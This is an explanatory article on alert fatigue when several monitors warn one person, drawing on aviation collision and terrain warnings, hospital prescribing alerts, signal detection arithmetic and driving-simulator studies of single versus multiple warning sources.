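# Alert fatigue when several monitors warn the same person

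## What layered warnings are and how a weaker response is measured

A person has alert fatigue when they respond to alerts more slowly, less often or less carefully because they have been exposed to many alerts, most of them unimportant. Researchers have studied it mainly in doctors and nurses, but pilots, plant operators, security analysts and people who oversee AI systems work under similar conditions. A monitor is any system that watches for a hazard and can raise an alert, such as a smoke detector, a collision sensor, a program that checks prescriptions or a classifier that reads the actions of an AI agent. A person has layered warnings when they receive alerts from two or more monitors, whether the monitors watch for one hazard or several.

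Ververs and Dorneich (2003), in *Evolution of an Integrated Aircraft Alerting and Notification System*, reprint a pilot's account of layered warnings on a departure from LaGuardia. The aircraft was climbing through cloud, about 1,000 feet above the ground, when its collision-avoidance system (TCAS, which tracks the transponders of nearby aircraft) sounded "traffic, traffic". It then called for a slower climb, and then for a descent of more than 2,000 feet per minute. The crew descended and came out of the cloud at 900 feet, and the ground proximity warning system (GPWS) sounded "too low, terrain". For a while, the command to descend and the terrain warning played at the same time. The pilot reasoned that a possible collision with another aircraft was better than a certain one with the ground, told the first officer to climb, and switched TCAS to a setting that could report traffic but not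 command a manoeuvre.

Ververs and Dorneich regard both alerts as valid. The two systems had no shared way to rank them, so the crew had to. The GPWS alert probably kept the crew from following the TCAS command into the ground. It also added to the noise in the cockpit, which ended with the pilot cutting off one monitor's commands without knowing whether another aircraft was still close.

So when a second monitor starts to warn the same person, does the chance that the person acts on a real hazard go up or down? A little algebra helps. Write H for the chance that at least one monitor raises an alert when the hazard is present, R for the chance that the person responds properly to that alert, and U for the chance that the person notices the hazard with no alert at all. Then:

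chance that the person acts = H × R + (1 − H) × U

An extra monitor will normally raise H. It may lower R if the alerts start to seem unreliable or arrive faster than anyone can deal with them, and it may lower U if the person stops looking. In an invented example that ignores U, one monitor catches 80% of hazards and the person responds properly to 90% of its alerts, so 72% of hazards get a proper response. A second monitor raises H to 95%. If R then drops to 70%, only 66.5% of hazards get a proper response, and the person was safer with one monitor. The second monitor improves safety only if R stays above about 76%.

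### The four outcomes of an alert decision

At any moment, a monitor such as a household smoke detector either raises an alert or stays silent, and the hazard is either present or absent, which gives four possible outcomes.

| | Smoke in the room | No smoke in the room |
|---|---|---|
| **Detector sounds** | Hit | False alarm (steam from a shower, say) |
| **Detector stays silent** | Miss | Correct silence |

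The hit rate is the share of real hazards that trigger an alert. The base rate is how often the hazard occurs among the events the monitor watches, and it is very low for most serious hazards. The share of alerts that are true, called the positive predictive value, depends on both the monitor and the base rate, so most alerts from a good detector of a rare hazard can still be false.

Colcombe (2006), in *Integrating Imperfect Automated Aids into a Multi-Task Situations*, a dissertation on cockpit traffic displays, separates two properties that determine how often a monitor misses a hazard or sounds a false alarm. Sensitivity is how well the monitor's sensors and algorithm can distinguish the hazard from its surroundings. (Medical papers often use the same word for the hit rate.) The threshold is how much evidence the monitor needs before it sounds. Better sensitivity can reduce both misses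 and false alarms, whereas a lower threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. Designers usually accept more false alarms when a miss could kill someone. There is a similar tradeoff between accuracy and warning time. An alert that sounded an instant before a collision could be almost perfectly accurate, but the pilot would have no time to use it.

The table leaves out nuisance alerts, which are correct by the monitor's rule but call for no action. They cause much of the trouble in practice. When burnt toast sets off a smoke detector, the smoke is real and the detector has worked as intended, but nobody needs to leave the house. Hospital software produces many such alerts. *Alert Fatigue by Other Names* (Kordek, 2013), a physician's review, quotes a colleague whose ordering system gave the maximum single dose of a common drug as 3.33 mg, although the drug came in a 5 mg pill. Kordek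 asked an interest group of specialists what makes an alert true and received over a dozen replies, which did not agree. Some relied on an official database of drug interactions, while others cared whether a doctor would have been glad of the interruption. A count of "false alerts" in a hospital therefore depends on who is counting, much more so than in a laboratory, where the experimenter decides when the hazard is present.

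Colcombe, following the psychologist Joachim Meyer, distinguishes two ways people can depend on a monitor. Compliance is acting when an alert sounds, and reliance is taking silence to mean that nothing is wrong. False alarms mostly reduce compliance, while misses mostly reduce reliance. Strong reliance frees a person for other work, but it is dangerous when the monitor misses something, because the person may have stopped checking.

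### Three arrangements of warnings

"More than one warning" can describe quite different situations. *White Paper on Multiple Independent Alerting Systems* (Kuchar, 1998) distinguishes them for aircraft, and the same distinctions apply in other fields.

Two monitors may watch for the same hazard, and their alerts can then confirm or contradict each other. Kuchar's example is GPWS and its enhanced version, EGPWS, which uses independent sensor information to look for threatening terrain. EGPWS should sound before GPWS, and pilots learn to expect that order. If GPWS sounds first, perhaps because of an error in the terrain database, the pilot has to work out why while also avoiding the terrain.

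Monitors may instead watch for different hazards, such as an engine fire and rising ground. An alert from one then gives no evidence for or against an alert from the other. The two alerts compete for the same few seconds of attention and sometimes, as at LaGuardia, for the same controls.

A single monitor may warn in stages. TCAS first draws attention to traffic and later commands a manoeuvre, but Kuchar does not count the two stages as separate systems. He counts systems as separate if their alerts rest on different information about the situation or on different alerting logic. A second stage adds an alert, and usually urgency, but not an independent assessment. By this test, the LaGuardia crew heard several messages from only two monitors.

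Kuchar also points out that overlapping warnings used to go to different people. GPWS warned the flight crew about terrain while a separate system warned air traffic controllers, so each person had one source to judge. Having overlapping monitors warn the same operator was still new in 1998, and he found little operational experience with it.

### Where the terms come from

The cry-wolf effect is a weaker response to true alerts after experience of false ones. Habituation is a weaker reaction to a signal because it has been repeated, and a person can habituate even to alerts that were all true. The term "cry wolf" comes from Aesop's fable of the shepherd boy. Kordek cites an account of Alexander the Great using false alarms as a tactic, wearing down King Porus with repeated noisy marches that came to nothing. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz set out a research programme on the idea in *Cry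 Wolf* (1984), with chapters on how the pacing of warnings and the probability of the threat alter what he called the false alarm effect. Bliss (1993), in *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, brought the question into research on alarm design.

"Alert fatigue" is a newer term and comes from medicine. Staff in anaesthesia and intensive care had complained of alarm fatigue for years before electronic prescribing spread. Kordek traces the newer phrase to a 2001 article by Peterson and Bates, who warned that too many alerts would lead pharmacists and physicians to ignore even the important ones. Its meaning has since shifted. The National Library of Medicine's index of medical terms defines *Alert Fatigue, Health Personnel* as mental fatigue. *Physicians' Perceptions on the usefulness of contextual information* reproduces a definition by van der Sijs that also describes a mental state, one that can lead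 people to override relevant alerts without justification. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* (Légat, Van Laere and colleagues, 2018) cites a behavioural definition, a doctor's declining responsiveness to a type of alert on repeated exposure. Measuring the mental state requires a workload questionnaire or something like it, and measuring the behaviour requires records over time, but many studies have neither.

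### How a response weakens, and how researchers measure it

A response can weaken by becoming slower or less frequent. Researchers usually measure speed as the time from the start of the alert to the first relevant action, such as pressing the brake. They measure frequency as the share of alerts that people act on, or as the override rate, the remaining share that people dismiss or leave without taking the recommended action.

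Accuracy is harder to measure because someone has to establish what the right response was. The experimenter already knows this in a simulator, but in a hospital a panel of pharmacists or physicians reviews the charts afterward to determine it.

The last kind of weakening is a loss of thoroughness, in which the person still responds but doesn't read the message or check the underlying data. McDaniel, Burlison and colleagues (2015), in *Alert dwell time*, tested whether historical log files could supply a measure of this, the time between when an alert appears and when it is dismissed. Dwell time is easy to collect but hard to interpret. A doctor who dismisses an alert in two seconds may have stopped reading, or may know the drug pair well enough to need no longer. Response speed is similarly ambiguous. Colcombe notes that people who trust an alarm may act on it at once without verifying it,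 so a fast response can be a mistake if the alarm is false.

Timing only people's reactions to alerts misses some of the harm from false alarms, which can also make people worse at other tasks. In Colcombe's four experiments, people watched a traffic display while either keeping a marker on target or holding items in memory. Alerting aids with more false alarms led to worse tracking and poorer memory.

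Medical research has mostly measured what is easiest to count. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews of electronic alerts to physicians. Twelve reported the number of alerts and ten the override rate, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate, and two reported response time. Only one defined alert fatigue operationally, and it used the number of alerts as a proxy. This assumes that more alerts cause more fatigue, which is the effect researchers would want to test.

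### Why a high override rate does not prove fatigue

It is correct to ignore a false alarm, or to dismiss a nuisance alert after recognising it as one. PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, accepts that clinicians should ignore most of the alerts they receive, but harm comes when they ignore the critical ones too. An override rate counts correct dismissals and dismissals of critical alerts together.

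The override rate can be a badly misleading measure of a weaker response. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) covers 23 studies, in which doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts and reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of those overrides appropriate. Common reasons for overriding were that the doctor would monitor the patient or that the patient had tolerated the drug before. In the study with the highest override rate, 96.2%, reviewers judged 84.5% of overrides appropriate, which leaves about 15 inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts. In another study, on alerts about doses for patients with poor kidney function, doctors overrode 78.2% of alerts, but only 29.4% of those overrides were appropriate, which leaves about 55 inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts. Judged by override rate alone, the first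 study would look worse, although the second had more inappropriate overrides per alert. The comparison is rough because the two studies covered different kinds of alert and used different judges.

Even inappropriate overrides can have causes other than fatigue. Ray and colleagues discuss a study in which alerts about drug interactions had the highest rate of inappropriate overrides but not the highest rate of overrides overall. General fatigue should raise override rates to a similar level for every type of alert. A problem confined to one type suggests that doctors were misjudging those alerts, perhaps because the design made it hard to see how severe the interaction was. Cutting the number of alerts would do little to fix a badly worded one, and might remove some that patients need.

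McCoy, Waitman and colleagues (2011), in *A framework for evaluating the appropriateness of clinical decision support alerts*, avoid much of this problem by judging the alert and the response separately. A good response to an appropriate alert is a success, and a good response to an inappropriate one is a justifiable override. Failing to act on an appropriate alert is non-adherence. Following an inappropriate alert can do harm, which an override rate cannot show because it counts the alert as accepted.

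Ray and colleagues would go further and reserve the word "fatigue" for a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline, after allowing for other influences such as seasonal workload. They present this as a proposal that still needs testing. The definition is valuable because it requires a change over time, which the word "fatigue" implies and a single override rate cannot show. But it would miss a doctor who was already worn down when the baseline began and so showed no decline.

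### Four things that studies vary

Suppose a family with one smoke detector adds a second in the kitchen. There are now two sources instead of one. The number of alerts will rise, perhaps steeply, because kitchens are smoky, and the share that are false or a nuisance will probably rise too. The number of distinct signals stays at one, because both detectors make the same noise. If the family starts to ignore the noise, the cause could be the added source, the extra alerts, the higher share of false or nuisance alerts, or the fact that nobody can tell by ear which detector has gone off.

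Experiments usually separate these factors by varying one or two and holding the rest fixed. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behavior in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task and alarms of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true, at several levels of urgency. That design can reveal much about the effects of false alarms but little about the effects of adding a second monitor. Colcombe varied the threshold of a traffic alert and whether it had two or three levels, so the number of distinct signals changed while the hazard stayed the same. The extra level did not offset the drawbacks of a low threshold.

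The number of warning sources and the number of distinct signals can also change in opposite directions. According to Ververs and Dorneich, the L-1011 airliner had almost 800 visual alerting functions before integrated systems began to combine such warnings. Guidance from the Department of Transportation (2013) calls for one tone for all master warnings and another for all master cautions, so many sources can reach the crew through two sounds. Hospital records can seldom be used to separate these factors, because a ward that installs another monitor usually gets more alerts, more false alerts and a new sound at the same time.

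## How a second monitor changes the number and the accuracy of alerts

Hospital records mix together factors that an invented example can separate by adding a monitor and holding everything else fixed. Suppose a car's collision sensor watches 10,000 events in which the car closes on something ahead. The base rate is 1%, so 100 events are real hazards and 9,900 are harmless. The sensor sounds on 90% of the real hazards (its hit rate) and 5% of the harmless events (its false-alarm rate). The false-alarm rate is easy to confuse with the share of alerts that are false.

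The sensor raises 90 true alerts and 495 false ones. That makes 585 alerts, of which only 15.4% are true. Bayes' rule, the general formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer for any monitor. With b for the base rate, H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate:

positive predictive value = (b × H) / (b × H + (1 − b) × F)

Here that is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0495), or 15.4%.

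### Why rare hazards make most alerts false

Harmless events outnumber hazards by 99 to 1 in the example, so mistakenly flagging even a small fraction of them produces more alerts than all the hazards do. If 10% of events were hazards, the same sensor would raise 900 true alerts and 450 false ones, so two thirds of its alerts would be true. If only one event in 1,000 were a hazard, fewer than 2% of its alerts would be true. For half the alerts to be true, the false-alarm rate has to be about as low as the base rate, which is very hard to achieve for a hazard as rare as a crash.

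*Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) argues that although engineers had developed car warning systems with high detection rates and low false-alarm rates, the probability of a collision after an alarm could still be quite low because collisions are so rare. The argument is analytical, so it shows what drivers would hear but not how they would react. Parasuraman and Riley blame many false alarms on designers who ignore the base rate, or how often the event occurs, when they balance false alarms against misses. Air traffic control has the same problem. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (Wickens and Colcombe) cites conflict detection systems in which well over half of the alarms may be false.

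Hazards are often much more common in laboratory experiments than in practice. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, had students search simulated baggage images, 30% of which contained a forbidden item. The most reliable version of the automated aid was set to give 27 true alerts and 7 false ones per 100 images, so 79% of its alerts were true. At a checkpoint where 1% of bags held a forbidden item, only about 8% of the same aid's alerts would be true. People's willingness to act on alerts in the experiment may therefore be a poor guide to their willingness at the checkpoint.

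### Two monitors on the same hazard

We add a second collision sensor with the same hit rate and false-alarm rate as the first. We assume for now that their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one sensor on a given event doesn't change the chance that the other also makes a mistake. The car could sound an alert when either sensor fires, or only when both do.

| Rule | True alerts | False alerts | Total | Share true |
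|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 90 | 495 | 585 | 15.4% |
| Either sensor fires | 99 | 965 | 1,064 | 9.3% |
| Both sensors fire | 81 | 25 | 106 | 76.6% |

Under the either rule, where one sensor is enough to trigger an alert, a hazard goes unflagged only if both sensors miss it, which happens 10% × 10% = 1% of the time. But a harmless event now has two chances to cause a false alarm. Compared with using one sensor, the driver gets nine more true alerts and about 470 more false ones, or 52 false alerts for each extra hazard flagged. Under the both rule, where both sensors must flag an event, the driver gets nine fewer true alerts and about 470 fewer false ones.

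A designer could also catch more hazards with a single sensor by lowering its threshold, but this usually causes more false alarms. In Wickens and Colcombe's experiments on cockpit traffic alerts, an alert with a high threshold caught 36 of 46 conflicts and sounded falsely for 10 of 34 harmless aircraft. With a lower threshold, it caught 42 of the conflicts and sounded falsely for 16 of the harmless aircraft.

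Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics of telling a signal from noise, usually represents the evidence from harmless and hazardous events as two overlapping bell curves. If the curves have equal width, the first sensor in the car could reach a 99% hit rate on its own only by raising about 2,700 false alerts. Adding a second, independent sensor also adds many false alerts, but the two together reach the same hit rate with a total of 965.

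### What an alert from only one monitor is worth

The either rule combines the sensors into one signal. If they report separately, the driver hears 1,170 alerts about 1,064 events, because 106 events set off both sensors. The other 958 or so events set off only one sensor. Of those, 18 are hazards, so an alert from exactly one sensor is true 1.9% of the time.

An alert from one sensor is less likely to be true when the other stays silent, because the silence is evidence against a hazard. When the sensor worked alone, 15.4% of its alerts were true. Before any alert, the odds of a hazard are 1 to 99. An alert is 18 times as likely on a hazard as on a harmless event (90% against 5%), so it multiplies the odds by 18. Silence is 9.5 times as likely on a harmless event as on a hazard (95% against 10%), so it divides the odds by 9.5. An alert from one sensor and silence from the other therefore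 slightly less than double the odds, and a hazard remains very unlikely. Two alerts multiply the odds by 324 (18 × 18), which raises the probability of a hazard to 76.6%.

The second sensor's silence is evidence that there is no hazard only if the sensor was working and could have detected the hazard. Suppose instead that the second sensor detects cars in the blind spot, that this hazard is equally common, and that the sensor is equally accurate. The driver again hears 1,170 alerts, and 15.4% of each sensor's alerts are still true. A second monitor on a different hazard can therefore double the number of alerts without making them less accurate.

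### How much weaker the response can get

If we ignore, for now, the hazards that the driver notices unaided, the formula from the previous section shows when a second sensor does harm. With one sensor, the chance of a proper response to a hazard is 0.90 times the driver's response rate. With two sensors under the either rule, it is 0.99 times the new response rate. The second sensor therefore leads to fewer proper responses if the response rate falls below 0.90/0.99 of its old value, a drop of more than 9.1%. A driver who used to respond properly to 90% of true alerts would have to stay above 81.8% for the second sensor to help.

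False alerts affect this calculation only by changing the response rate. Experiments have to measure how strongly people react to low accuracy.

The margin shrinks if the driver would have noticed some of the missed hazards anyway, because the second sensor then adds less. If they notice half of the hazards that trigger no alert, a fall of about 4% in the response rate is enough to cancel the second sensor's benefit. The margin is smaller still if the driver also looks at the road less because there are two sensors.

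When the sensors report separately, the driver might sensibly respond to double alerts as before and ignore single ones, which are false 98% of the time. But this amounts to the both rule. The driver would act on fewer hazards than with one sensor, because 18 of the 99 flagged hazards set off only one sensor. To match the one-sensor total, the driver would have to respond to true single alerts half as often as to double ones. That means stopping for alerts that are almost always false, which a reviewer with limited time may be unable to do.

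If the second monitor covers a different hazard, the response rate can fall much further before the monitor does more harm than good. If the two hazards are equally common and equally harmful, and the driver would notice neither without an alert, the response rate could halve before the total number of proper responses fell. Any drop in the response rate would still reduce protection against the original hazard.

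### When monitors make the same mistakes

It is optimistic to assume that two monitors make errors independently. Two cameras can fail in the same fog, and one reflective road sign can set off two radars. Even two programs with different logic, which Kuchar would count as separate systems, can both be wrong if they rely on the same faulty sensor.

Suppose each collision sensor still detects 90% of hazards, but their misses overlap, so that together they detect only 92% instead of 99%. The second sensor then detects only two of every ten hazards that the first misses. The break-even ratio becomes 0.90/0.92, so adding the second sensor is a net loss if the driver's response rate falls by more than about 2.2%, for example from 90% of true alerts to below 88%.

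If the false alarms remain independent, the driver gets the same 470 extra false alerts for those two hazards, or 235 per hazard. Lowering the first sensor's threshold would be better. On the bell-curve model, that sensor alone could reach a 92% hit rate with about 635 false alerts, compared with 965 for the pair.

Now suppose the sensors' false alarms overlap. Each sensor still has a 5% false-alarm rate, but both sound on 4% of harmless events, while their misses are independent. The either rule now produces only 594 false alerts, because many harmless events set off both sensors. But agreement between the sensors becomes much weaker evidence of a real event.

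| | Independent errors | Overlapping misses | Overlapping false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards flagged by at least one sensor | 99 | 92 | 99 |
| False alerts under the either rule | 965 | 965 | 594 |
| Share true when either fires | 9.3% | 8.7% | 14.3% |
| Share true when both fire | 76.6% | 78.0% | 17.0% |
| Share true when exactly one fires | 1.9% | 0.4% | 8.3% |

When the two sensors' false alarms overlap, an alert from both is true 17% of the time, barely more often than an alert from one sensor used alone, so a driver who took it as confirmation would greatly overestimate the danger. When their misses overlap, an alert from exactly one of the two sensors is true less often than the 1% base rate, so it should make the driver slightly less worried.

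A designer cannot decide whether to install both monitors from the accuracy of each one alone. *Psychoacoustic models of group signal detection* (Sorkin and Dai, 1993) shows that the best performance a group of detectors can achieve depends on how many there are, how sensitive each one is and how closely their observations correlate. The designer therefore has to run both monitors on the same events and count how often they fail together.

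### The person as another detector

The person who receives an alert can usually look at the road, the instruments or the patient before acting. *Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985) treats the automated monitor and its human operator as one detection system. In this model, each receives its own noisy channel of information, and the two channels are partially correlated. When the monitor raises an alert, the operator may examine the data and confirm or reject the alert.

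Designers normally choose the threshold that gives the monitor the best balance of hits and false alarms. Sorkin and Woods found that this threshold is not the best one for the monitor and operator together. Their joint performance depends heavily on how the threshold interacts with the operator's checking strategy. Sorkin and Woods concluded that designers could make large gains by adjusting the monitor to the operator's workload. In Wickens and Colcombe's summary, the pair may do better than the operator alone only when the monitor's false-alarm rate is relatively low.

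The either rule raised the combined false-alarm rate from 5% to 9.75% only because both sensors kept their original thresholds. If the designer makes each sensor stricter, so that it catches about 68% of hazards alone, two independent sensors still catch 90% between them. On the bell-curve model, they raise about 142 false alerts, compared with 495 for one sensor at its original threshold, and 39% of their alerts are true, up from 15.4%. Most of this advantage depends on the sensors' errors being independent.

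Wickens and Colcombe's results seem to favour more false alarms, since accuracy was higher with an alert that gave four false alarms for every miss than with one that gave equal numbers of each. However, more than half of the aircraft in their task were conflicts. Colcombe explains in her dissertation that the threshold that produces the fewest errors is low when the hazard is common and higher when it is rare. Their result is therefore weak evidence for a low threshold on a rare hazard, although the serious consequences of a miss may still justify one.

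The benefit of adding a person also depends on what information they have that the monitor lacks. In *The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays*, Elvers and Elrif (1997) had people work with an automated alarm while also doing a tracking task. The person's information was either independent of the alarm's or overlapped with it partly or fully. The more it overlapped, the worse the pair became at telling normal from abnormal states. The alarm's benefits did not always outweigh its drawbacks, especially with more overlap, which Elvers and Elrif thought was closer to real conditions.

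A person using a monitor can do worse than the monitor alone. In Zhou's experiment, people using the most reliable aid with simple alerts scored about 11% higher than the aid alone on d′, a measure of how far apart the two bell curves lie. When the same aid graded its alerts by confidence, their average d′ was 1.87, against 2.56 for the aid alone. Each reliability group had only six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

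### What the arithmetic leaves out

The calculations count an alert as a hit however late it comes. *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids* (Jones, 2007) points out that drivers are more likely to avoid a hazard when they have more time to respond. A second monitor that caught no additional hazards could still save lives by detecting the same ones two seconds sooner, but the break-even calculation would not include that benefit.

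They also sort every event into hazard or no hazard. *Fuzzy signal detection theory* (Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock, 2000) questions this division because what counts as a signal can vary with context and over time. In Wickens and Colcombe's task, an aircraft passing at three miles was a conflict and one passing at four miles was not, but a pilot might reasonably want to hear about both. Nuisance alerts cause the opposite problem because they count as true, which raises the measured accuracy without helping anyone.

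Finally, the example treats the 10,000 events as separate, whereas real monitors run continuously. A detector beside a steamy bathroom may sound ten times during one shower, and whoever counts the alerts has to decide whether to record one false alarm or ten.

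## Driving experiments that compare one source of warnings with several

The arithmetic of adding a monitor doesn't show how much a driver's response changes when a second system starts to warn them. Researchers have studied this in driving simulators and on test tracks. With an extra source or signal, drivers responded more slowly in some experiments, faster in others, and no differently in one. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the experimenters changed.

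### One alarm sound or four

A car with four warning systems can give each system its own sound or use one sound for all of them. In *Effects of Single versus Multiple Warnings on Driver Performance*, Cummings, Kilgore and colleagues (2007) compared these arrangements in a simulator with 40 drivers. Half of the drivers heard the same master alarm for every hazard. The other half heard a high, fast tone for a hazard ahead and a two-note tone for a car approaching fast from behind. When a gust of wind pushed the car out of its lane, they heard the sound of a rumble strip from the speaker on the side it was pushed toward. Drivers also regularly had to solve simple arithmetic problems on a screen inside the car, which was meant to draw their eyes off the road.

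Drivers took an average of 1.079 seconds to respond to true alerts with the master alarm and 1.078 seconds with the distinct alarms. Both groups responded correctly to 72% of all alerts. The experiment could have missed a small difference in response time, but the standard errors suggest that a true difference of more than about 0.14 seconds would be hard to reconcile with the data. A car at 55 mph travels about 11 feet in that time.

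With distinct alarms, the driver knows where to look but first has to remember what each sound means. With a master alarm, the driver skips that step and looks around for the problem. Cummings and colleagues think the master alarm worked because hazards ahead and lane drifts are easy to see. By that reasoning, a distinct sound should have helped most with the car behind, which was the hardest hazard to spot, but they found no sign of this. The data on that hazard were also the weakest. The simulator could not classify a fifth of the responses to it, because a driver who already had the accelerator on the floor could not press it harder.

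Every driver received 32 alerts per drive, one every 30 to 45 seconds, whether the alerts used one sound or four. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the effect of adding a monitor. In *Integrating Automobile Multiple Intelligent Warning Systems*, a master's thesis on the same experiment, Ho (2006) suggests that a master alert could help by reducing the total number of alerts, but here it replaced four sounds with one and left the number of alerts unchanged. Four sounds are also easy to learn. Military aircrew have had trouble recalling what their many warning sounds mean, according to earlier research that Cummings and colleagues cite.

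The same experiment varied the share of false alarms, which mattered far more than the choice of sounds. Each driver made one drive in which 24 of the 32 alerts were true and another in which only 8 were. Drivers correctly did nothing in response to 98.3% of false alarms when they were rare, but only 60.7% when they were common. The average driver braked or swerved unnecessarily about nine times on the drive with many false alarms, while only about one driver in seven would have done so at all on the other drive.

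Drivers with more false alarms reacted to more of them, which is the opposite of what alert fatigue would predict. One likely reason is that braking unnecessarily had no consequences in the simulator, so it made sense to play safe. Drivers also overestimated how well they could spot a false alarm. Depending on the type of hazard, 82% to 92% said they could, but by the objective measure the figure was 49% to 66%. Cummings and colleagues warn that sudden braking without cause could set off a chain reaction in dense traffic.

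Drivers also showed some signs of weaker responses. They responded less accurately to true alarms as well as false ones, although most errors were reactions to false alarms. They were no slower to respond to hazards ahead or lane drifts, but took longer with the car behind. They may have wanted to check the mirror before trusting an alarm that was usually wrong.

When false alarms were common, drivers using the master alarm did better at the sums than drivers using distinct alarms (p = 0.049), which may mean that telling four sounds apart took some effort. There was no such difference when false alarms were few. Drivers also sped for 3.4% of the distance when false alarms were common, compared with 8.5% when they were few, so the alarms may have made them generally more cautious.

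Cummings and colleagues conclude that drivers may be better off without warnings if many of them are false. Their experiment cannot establish this because every drive had alarms. It needed a drive without alarms to show how many hazards the drivers would have handled on their own.

### Two screens for the same messages

Lerner, Robinson and colleagues (2014) tested the effect of adding a source more directly in *Human Factors for Connected Vehicles*, a report for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. The report concerns cars that exchange data by radio with other vehicles and with roadside equipment. Such a car could warn its driver about roughly sixteen kinds of situation, from a vehicle in the blind spot to a slippery road. Some warnings might come from the car's own system and others from a phone.

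In the report's fourth experiment, 52 people drove around a police training track in Maryland. The car had a seven-inch screen in the dashboard and a four-inch screen, like a phone's, on the windshield to the left of the steering wheel. Each device had its own graphics and sounds. The number of sources varied, but every driver received 13 urgent crash warnings, 40 less urgent messages on their own (about low fuel, nearby restaurants or incoming texts, for example) and 8 more that came three seconds before a warning.

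When drivers recognised an urgent warning, they had to honk the horn as fast as they could. They then had to find which of ten small lights around the car had turned red. No real hazard appeared, so finding the light stood in for locating the danger.

| Group | Average time to honk |
|---|---|
| Phone screen only | 1.33 s |
| Dashboard screen only | about 1.57 s |
| Both screens, working independently | 1.86 s |
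| Both screens, with warnings clearing any message on the other screen | 1.79 s |
| Messages from both devices on the dashboard screen | 1.60 s |

The dashboard-only figure is an estimate based on the average of 1.63 seconds over all drivers, assuming the groups were about equal in size.

The phone-only group was significantly faster than each of the three groups with two sources. No other pair of groups differed significantly, so the dashboard-only group was not reliably faster than any group with two sources. Lerner and colleagues did not correct for the number of comparisons. Five groups make ten pairs, and a standard correction would require a p-value below 0.005 for each. The phone-only group's advantage over the group with everything on the dashboard would probably fail that test, and its advantages over the other two groups might also fail.

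Comparing 1.33 seconds with 1.86 probably overstates the delay caused by a second screen. The phone screen was closer to the driver's line of sight and its sounds came from the device itself, so the phone-only group may have been fast because the phone was well placed. Compared with the dashboard-only estimate, the second screen added about 0.3 seconds, in which a car at 60 mph travels about 26 feet.

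It is fairer to compare how quickly different groups responded to the same warnings. Drivers responded to the phone's warnings in 1.29 seconds when it was the only device, and in 1.81 seconds when both devices worked independently. Responses to dashboard warnings took about 0.4 seconds longer with two prioritised screens than with the dashboard alone, but that difference was not significant. Lerner and colleagues estimated the general delay at 0.2 to 0.4 seconds, which is reasonable for a small experiment but far from settled.

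The missed warnings also suggest an advantage for a single source. Drivers failed to honk at 3% of the warnings, about 20 of 676. The dashboard-only group missed significantly fewer than any of the groups with two sources, and putting everything on the dashboard led to fewer misses than using two screens. However, the phone-only group, not the dashboard-only group, had the clear advantage in speed. With so few misses, one or two inattentive drivers could account for much of the difference in misses between groups.

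### What made two screens slower

Lerner and colleagues used the eight warnings that followed a less urgent message to check the obvious explanation, that drivers were still reading one screen when the other gave a warning. In the two groups that used both screens, drivers honked after 1.74 seconds when a warning came on its own, 1.72 seconds when it followed a message on the other screen, and 1.49 seconds when it followed a message on the same screen.

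A recent message therefore did not slow anyone down, and it helped when it had already drawn the driver's attention to the right place. Having two screens slowed drivers even when the other screen had shown nothing for half a minute. The delay seems to come from having to watch two places, not from a queue of messages.

This also explains why clearing the other screen helped little. It could affect only the 4 of the 13 warnings that followed a message on the other screen, and drivers were no slower with those than with warnings that came alone. Moving everything to the dashboard helped more because it gave the driver one place to look, even though it kept both devices' graphics and sounds. The average time was then close to the dashboard-only estimate.

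The delay was in recognising the warning. Once drivers had honked, the number of devices made no significant difference to how quickly they found the red light. The results might differ with real hazards, because a driver who sees brake lights ahead has less need to look at either screen. Lerner and colleagues note that their drivers may have depended on the screens more than drivers in traffic would.

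Where people put a second device could matter more than having two devices. Lerner and colleagues describe a test-track study by Klauer and colleagues (2011) in which drivers who could put a phone wherever they liked often left it in a cup holder. These drivers were much less likely to respond to the phone's red-light warning than drivers who saw the warning on a mounted screen.

A second device could still make up for a 0.3-second delay by detecting hazards earlier than the car's own system. The experiment could not show this benefit, because the second device had no information of its own and only delivered half of the messages that a single device delivered in the other groups.

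### A second alert in the same emergency

Drivers sometimes swerve to avoid a suddenly braking car, then nearly hit another car in the next lane. A forward collision system could warn about the first danger and a lane-change system about the second. But the second alert would arrive while the driver was busy with the first, and might startle or confuse them. Some designers have therefore considered suppressing the second alert.

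In the third experiment in the report by Lerner and colleagues, Virginia Tech researchers tested drivers on a closed road and expected them to have difficulty with a second alert. (Fitch and colleagues also published the experiment as a journal article in 2014.) Each driver followed a pickup truck at about 40 mph while searching a tablet for an app that did not exist, as another car moved into the driver's blind spot. The truck then dropped a large cardboard box onto the road, and a forward collision alert sounded as the box landed. For half of the drivers, swerving left also triggered a lane-change alert, on average 2.76 seconds after the first.

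Of the 51 drivers, 26 swerved left into the second danger. Thirteen stopped before the box, five swerved right and three hit it. In the other four cases, the box failed to drop, the driver withdrew, or the other car had already gone past. Losing half the sample weakens the experiment but does not bias the comparison, because the second alert sounded only after the swerve and so could not have affected who swerved.

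Drivers who heard both alerts started to steer back after an average of 1.70 seconds, compared with 2.76 seconds for those who heard one. All 13 drivers with two alerts steered back, as did 11 of the 13 with one. The 2.76-second average leaves out the two drivers who never steered back, so the difference in times may understate the benefit of the second alert.

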